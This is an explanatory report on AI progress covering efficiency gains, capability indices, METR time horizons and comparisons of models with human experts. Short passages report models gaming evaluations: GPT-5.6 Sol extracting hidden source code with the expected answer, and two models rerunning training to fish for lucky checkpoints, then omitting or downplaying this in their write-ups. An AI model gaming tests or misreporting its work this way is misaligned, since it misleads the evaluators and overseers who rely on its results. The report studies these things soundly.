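| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
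|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach, methods only | 1.6 times | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |
| Scher, median | 16 times | – |

Low estimates of the contribution from better methods come mostly from small controlled experiments, and high ones from finished products, which also benefit from post-training, text written by stronger models, and practice on the kinds of questions in the tests. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one, can by itself make the model look 30 or 40 times as efficient, because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

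Epoch AI's best guess includes post-training, and its author, Anson Ho, finds the number hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not that different.

The gains also appear to vary by task, which a single efficiency figure for AI would hide. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* covers about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of its six tests, the best scores for a given amount of pretraining compute stayed close to those predicted from earlier models, but in mathematical reasoning they kept rising.

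### A worked example

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated with logarithms, and compute's share is log 4 / log 12, or 56 percent. The table compares this case with the lowest estimate above and with Epoch AI's guess.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from compute | Share from efficiency | Growth over four years |
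|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 6.3 times | 75% | 25% | 1,600 times |
| 3 times | 12 times | 56% | 44% | 21,000 times |
| 10 times | 40 times | 38% | 62% | 2.6 million times |

Better methods contribute from a quarter to well over half of the growth, depending on the estimate. The four-year totals differ by a factor of more than 1,600, so a forecast based on effective compute depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. The calculation also treats compute and methods as independent, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer who stopped adding compute would also lose some of the efficiency growth.

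### The densing law

Other researchers measure progress per parameter instead of per unit of compute. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the smallest number that a reference model would need to perform equally well. If a model with 4 billion parameters matches a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. Using five benchmarks, they found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months. The figure usually cited now is 3.5 months, which means that the number of parameters needed for a given score falls almost elevenfold in a year. Tsinghua University, where the team works, credits better model design, training algorithms and data processing.

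Density ignores how much text a model trained on, so the law does not mean that training gets elevenfold cheaper. Any improvement that Meta gained by training Llama 3 on far more text than Llama 2 counts as higher density, even though the extra training took more compute. Xiao's group also notes that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference model.

Li tested whether the law holds for knowledge, using the obscure questions designed for estimating model sizes. The test covered 100 open-weight models with known release dates from September 2023 to June 2026. Li fitted

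accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × months

so that c measures how much accuracy improves each month among models of the same size. In this fit, a tenfold increase in size adds 14.9 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy should therefore rise by 14.9 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement at all.

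The two researchers who found the errors in Li's first size estimates checked this result too. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, they report that it held up on 96 models when they allowed for differences between developers and model families, removed models in reasoning mode and changed the scoring. But they think Li went too far in claiming to have falsified the densing law, which was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

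### Skills that fit into fewer parameters and facts that do not

Li repeated the calculation with scores that developers had published on well-known tests. The gains below are for models of equal size.

| Test | Models | Gain per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (Li) | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
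| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points in a year for models of a given size. At a fixed size, models improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Some of that may be due to training aimed at the tests, and the SimpleQA data cover only ten models, but the results agree with those from the larger test of obscure facts.

Li attributes the pattern to how much a model has to store. A method for solving equations works on many equations, so a better-trained model can handle more problems with the same parameters, whereas each obscure fact takes up its own space. Better training can make room for more facts by helping the model store skills more compactly, but it can't reduce the space each fact needs.

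The line may also be flat because developers see little benefit in teaching models about little-known researchers and museums, and devote the training to other things. If so, current models could hold more facts than they do. Either way, in the period Li studied, a developer who wanted a model to know more of these obscure facts without looking them up had to make it larger.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

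Most of the efficiency estimates above leave out much of what has changed since late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions teaches these models to use the extra length, for instance by checking their work and trying another approach.

Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Epoch AI, estimated that early reasoning models performed as well on tests such as GPQA and MATH as ordinary models with roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this improvement as being as large as the Transformer's, at least on some benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the Transformer brought the same gain as using about 7 times the compute, with a range from 3 to 46.

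The tenfold figure describes a single step. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast reinforcement learning has improved since then, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Anthropic has estimated that better post-training brings threefold gains a year, but it called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning.

Returns to reinforcement learning probably also depend on scale. According to Epoch AI, Khatri and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that better reinforcement-learning algorithms change the slope of the training curve, so their advantage grows as developers spend more. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort.

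Longer reasoning adds little factual knowledge. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 points on obscure questions. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest ones. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning is also expensive because the developer pays for it again with every answer. Suppose a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token it shows, so that each answer costs eleven times as much. To get the same tenfold gain from pretraining, the developer could train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the text. This would cost ten times as much to train, but each answer would cost only 3.2 times as much rather than eleven times. Reasoning is cheaper for a small number of hard problems,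 while a larger model may be cheaper for a service that answers billions of questions.

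## The measured pace of capability gains

Estimating how much better methods save requires a measure of performance that stays comparable for years. Most tests of AI don't last that long.

### Why a single test is a poor measure of speed

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced math problems, 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Even a much better model could hardly score higher on any of them.

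Test questions also leak into training data. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing test, was no longer useful. Models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores could therefore rise because models had memorized answers, or stall because of faulty grading.

Even a clean test has an arbitrary scale. When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. At that pace, about three points a month, the score would pass 100 percent within nine months, so the gains will have to slow down even if models improve as fast as ever. A gain from 10 to 20 percent also may not reflect the same improvement as one from 70 to 80, because scores depend on how many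 questions of each difficulty the test contains.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so that harder tests can take over as older ones saturate. It uses the framework that Ho and colleagues developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

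where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Schools use the same technique to compare students who took different exams. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

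The program does not use release dates or training compute, so it has no built-in assumption that newer or larger models are better. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A point is therefore one-twentieth of the difference between those two models. What it means for test results depends on the slope, as two benchmarks of equal difficulty show:

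| | WeirdML (programming) | ARC-AGI (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a record on release. From the first reasoning models in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best models would go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI in about 11 months and on WeirdML in two and a half years.

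Claude Fable 5 scored 162, with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166. Extending the trend line gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Lee puts that model at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI later switched to its current Bayesian method for fitting the index on November 4, according to its *Our latest work*. The 14-point trend uses data from before that change.

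### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using two collections of longer tasks and 66 new short ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

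METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks.
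2. The model, equipped with tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and rescore them.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

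A model with a two-hour horizon has a better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a worse one on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not measure how long a model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

### The doubling times and the newest values

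Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January. The change lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
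|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2025 | Since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Revised tasks, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Revised tasks, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Before the revision, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days, almost the same as the November figure. Much of the difference between tenfold and 17-fold annual growth could therefore come from the choice of tasks.

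The newest horizon estimates are the least precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval for the latter of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 failed too few of the tasks to show clearly where its limit lay. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

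METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats runs with cheating.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is second-hand and rough, but it fits the trend. A rise from five hours in November 2025 to 40 in September 2026 is three doublings in ten months.

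### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math tests and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

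WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for as heavily. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

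The timing of the acceleration does not perfectly match the release of reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

The scores of non-reasoning models also suggest that the speedup started earlier. Their top score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score has a margin of error of several points either way, so the exact timing is uncertain, but reasoning was probably not the only cause of the speedup.

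### Mythos Preview and a possible second acceleration

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On this version, its models improved by about 15.7 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored far above that trend. If the trend changed at Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the old one. At that rate, the models gained as much in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as they would have in 8.6 months at the old rate.

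The figure depends on which model marks the break in the trend. If the trend changed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the new rate was 28.8 points a year, only 1.86 times the old one. Reading the two scores off Anthropic's chart gives a gain of about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate. A delay of a month or two in an announcement would also have changed the slope a great deal. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. A larger or better pretraining run could have produced a one-time jump, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

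Later models provide better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unreleased models and internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the result as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but the internal models make that reading hard to defend.

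*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's investigators attribute most of the continuing speedup to AI doing part of the research. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Faster progress at one company can also mean that it is catching up. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best model gained 15.6 points between September 2025 and June 2026, or about 22 points a year. Anthropic started that period about 3 points behind OpenAI and ended it almost 1 point ahead, so nearly 4 of the 15.6 points came from closing the gap and taking the lead.

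The speedup in capability gains in 2024 is well supported, but the public record across companies shows no clear second one. GPT-6 Astra fell on the trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June, and METR's November estimate of the doubling time was no shorter than its January estimate. A second speedup since late 2025 is likely at Anthropic, but its size is uncertain, and it may not appear at other companies until they release comparable models.

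### Criticisms of the two measures

The ECI has no natural unit. Its formula and two anchor models determine what a point is, much as the design of an IQ test does for an IQ point. The index can rank models and reveal a change of pace, but it can't show that the step from 130 to 140 represents as much added ability as the step from 150 to 160. A straight line on this scale might curve on another. Epoch AI found the same break in METR's horizons, which use a different scale, and this is its best response to that concern.

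A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra's six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the overall rate.

A tenfold increase in task length, measured in human time, does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed almost in a straight line. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the doublings since Claude 3.7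 Sonnet, which was already past 30 minutes in early 2025.

There are too few long tasks. METR (2026) had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. The mix of tasks at each length often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set had measured human times. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

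The people METR timed are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed their results, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. Counting those raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful times suggested. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, since an error that affects all task lengths equally raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but whether it did can't be determined from the public data.

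METR thinks its task times are probably longer than experts would need in their own jobs. The people it hired had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer about two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time.

Critics object most to the choice of tasks. Nearly all are self-contained technical problems with clear goals and automatic grading, unlike most work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It also reports that models do markedly worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable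 Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

The doubling times are therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves. Both describe technical work with checkable results much better than they describe work in general.

### Parameters, compute and capability side by side

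| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Active parameters, GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 2020 to 2026 | 0.92 times (fell) |
| Training compute of the largest runs | Since 2020 | 5 times |
| 50% time horizon | Since 2019 | 3.3 to 3.6 times |
| 50% time horizon | Since 2024 | 10 to 17 times |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points |
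| ECI, reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 points |

Time horizons have grown faster than training compute since 2024, but this does not mean that models gain ability faster than developers add compute. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long does not have ten times the ability, and the ECI, which covers many of the same models, rises by a fixed number of points instead of multiplying.

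Training compute grew about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, both before and after 2024, though the recent figures are less certain. Each doubling was associated with a gain of about 2.6 points on the ECI among non-reasoning models and about 6 points among reasoning models. Neither training compute nor parameter count sped up enough to explain the faster gains among reasoning models.

Epoch AI points to other changes over the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning. Developers can also use models more heavily. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

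## Tests of AI against human performance

For its time horizons, METR uses people only to measure how long each task takes. Other researchers have compared models with people directly in mathematics, medicine, programming and AI research. The models do better than people in some tests and much worse in others.

These tests help show whether AI is surpassing human performance, but they provide almost no evidence about whether model size is the reason, because none of them isolates the effect of parameter count.

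### What "better than people" can mean

A test may compare a model with average adults, trained specialists, the world's best specialists or a team. Almost any chatbot can answer more medical questions correctly than the average adult. A general practitioner is harder to beat, and a hospital team whose members can consult one another is harder still. A model can do better than the practitioner and worse than the team on the same case.

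A test may compare AI with people on one task or on a whole job. Diagnosing a disease from a written case is one task. A doctor's job also includes examining the patient, noticing what the referral letter left out and following up when treatment fails.

Results also depend on the test conditions. A test may let people use textbooks, colleagues and search engines, or forbid all of them. It may give both sides equal time or an equal budget, and an equal budget usually favors the model because an expert's time costs far more than running the model. Most tests also bar the people from using AI, although at work the realistic alternative to an AI working alone is often a person using AI.

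Amodei's phrase "better than humans at essentially everything" is the hardest standard to meet, because it includes outperforming the best specialists and doing whole jobs. Aschenbrenner's claim requires only that models can do one job, that of an AI researcher, so tests of AI research are especially relevant to it.

### Contest problems and open problems in mathematics

AI equaled the best human result at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had both announced perfect scores for their systems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). The systems therefore did better than about 99 percent of a very strong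 group of teenagers. The contest can't show which of the perfect scorers is best, because nobody can score above 100 percent.

Open research problems have no such ceiling, and they test AI against every specialist who has tried to solve them. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. It means that any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. That month, a proof made with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

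Some of these results come from people working with AI. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a proof by a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. It is hard to measure how much Pagano and the agents each contributed.

These proofs show that AI can solve mathematical problems that no person had solved. Its success rate is unclear because companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely list failed attempts.

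### Medical diagnosis and the choice of doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* in October, of a system called MAI-DxO. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses before settling on one.

박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 22 percent right without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet search. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

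An earlier version of the study used a weaker human baseline. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that the system diagnosed up to 85 percent of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. As The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, the 21 doctors in that comparison were all generalists and worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Giving doctors references, or more ordinary cases, shrinks the system's lead considerably:

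| Cases | Doctors' references | Doctors correct | AI correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 version | None | 19.9% | 85% | 4.3 |
| Journal cases, 2026 version | None | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, 2026 version | Textbooks and internet | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 version | – | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

The system's score hardly changes from row to row, so most of the difference between "four times as good" and "1.7 times as good" comes from changes in the doctors' scores.

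Even the physicians with references would not normally handle the journal's cases. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that hospitals usually send such patients to specialists or to teams from several fields, and that the study tested neither. The study therefore supports the claim that AI diagnoses difficult written cases much better than a generalist working alone, but it is unknown whether AI would beat a specialist team. The emergency cases are a fairer match for the physicians, and the system's lead on them is still large.

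According to 凤凰网, much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and Microsoft's panel arrangement added to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

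### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and people choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, the researcher, human or AI, tries to get the best possible score on a problem such as selecting training text or modeling human preferences. The researcher describes each experiment in words rather than writing code, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single GPU and reports the result. Every attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours by the clock, whichever comes first.

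This is a stronger human baseline than most. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting and used only the best human attempt at each task. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure is

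compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed / GPU time the model needed

with both times measured at the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the best experts.

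Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, at an average of $282 per attempt, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. On the same budget, the model could have made more than 30 attempts or thought for longer.

Models' efficiency has improved faster than the quality of their final results. The best compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Near the end of a long project, each further improvement tends to take many experiments, so a small lead in quality can correspond to a large lead in compute. "2.3 times as efficient" therefore does not mean that the model's solutions were 2.3 times as good.

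Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.0 different amounts of inference compute, and its multiplier rose with the amount. When they made it keep thinking between experiments, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no gain. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so size can't explain all of the differences between results on this test.

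The experts handled uncertainty better than Fable 5.1. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

None of the 540 AI solutions examined for novelty contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, and 92 percent of them were tuned versions or combinations of known methods. People and models both do well on problems like these by adapting existing methods, so the test can't show who is better at inventing new ones.

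### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI models can invent new methods. Human researchers had recently published a paper on a training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to two models that had never seen that paper and asked them to find a new method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the models' gains with those of the human method.

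GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 percent of the human method's gain. A more generous assessment gives 35 percent, but that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol seems to have got its gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5 got 2 percent, effectively no improvement, according to the full report of the same name (Owen 2026).

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

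GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not match the original method, even though they came out later and the paper was probably in their training data. Part of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out the idea.

The human baseline in this comparison is unusually strong because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most research projects don't produce one. A randomly chosen researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed too. The test shows that these models fell far short of a successful human project, but not how they compare with a typical one. It also covers only one invention.

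### Answering open research questions

In both of those tests, the researcher can see from a score whether an idea has worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 without such a score. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for GPUs to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

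The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent's conclusions didn't follow from its evidence, and the reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments in both papers. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original papers, then abandoned them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

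The agents also managed the project poorly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They had other AI systems review drafts dozens of times, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human authors raised later, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

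The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They had also spent months on work that the agents had six days to do. But Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers so plainly poor that bias probably did not decide the outcome, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Opus 4.8 was also tested in TasteVal, where its compute multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. It was thus roughly level with the best experts at improving a score, but could not produce an acceptable paper on an open question. Its coding ability was sufficient for both tasks, but only the open question required it to decide for itself what would count as a good answer.

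### Why ability is so uneven

Models do well in mathematics and programming partly because a program can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported that the model beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Each agent had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and hidden tests scored the result.

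Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much a clear score helps the models. They rewrote four of their tasks to remove any explanation of how the work would be judged and any way to check it along the way. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked on the original versions and would probably have done worse on the unclear ones too, so the new figures understate the models' performance relative to people.

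Models seem weakest at deciding what is worth doing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models conduct research on their own without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

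Judgment is the hardest ability to test, because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model may be barely better than guessing and is probably worse than human researchers.

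The human figure depends on which pairs the benchmark includes, though, because people will score high on a test made of questions on which people agree. The experts' initial judgments matched those of outside researchers only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the experts discussed their scores and the benchmark's makers kept only the judgments they felt sure of.

It is unclear whether models' judgment will remain weak. Developers may have trained for it less because it is hard to score. On TasteVal, removing the clear score hurt the older and newer models' performance by similar proportions. This does not suggest that models are improving more slowly on unclear problems than on clear ones, but two models and four tasks are thin evidence.

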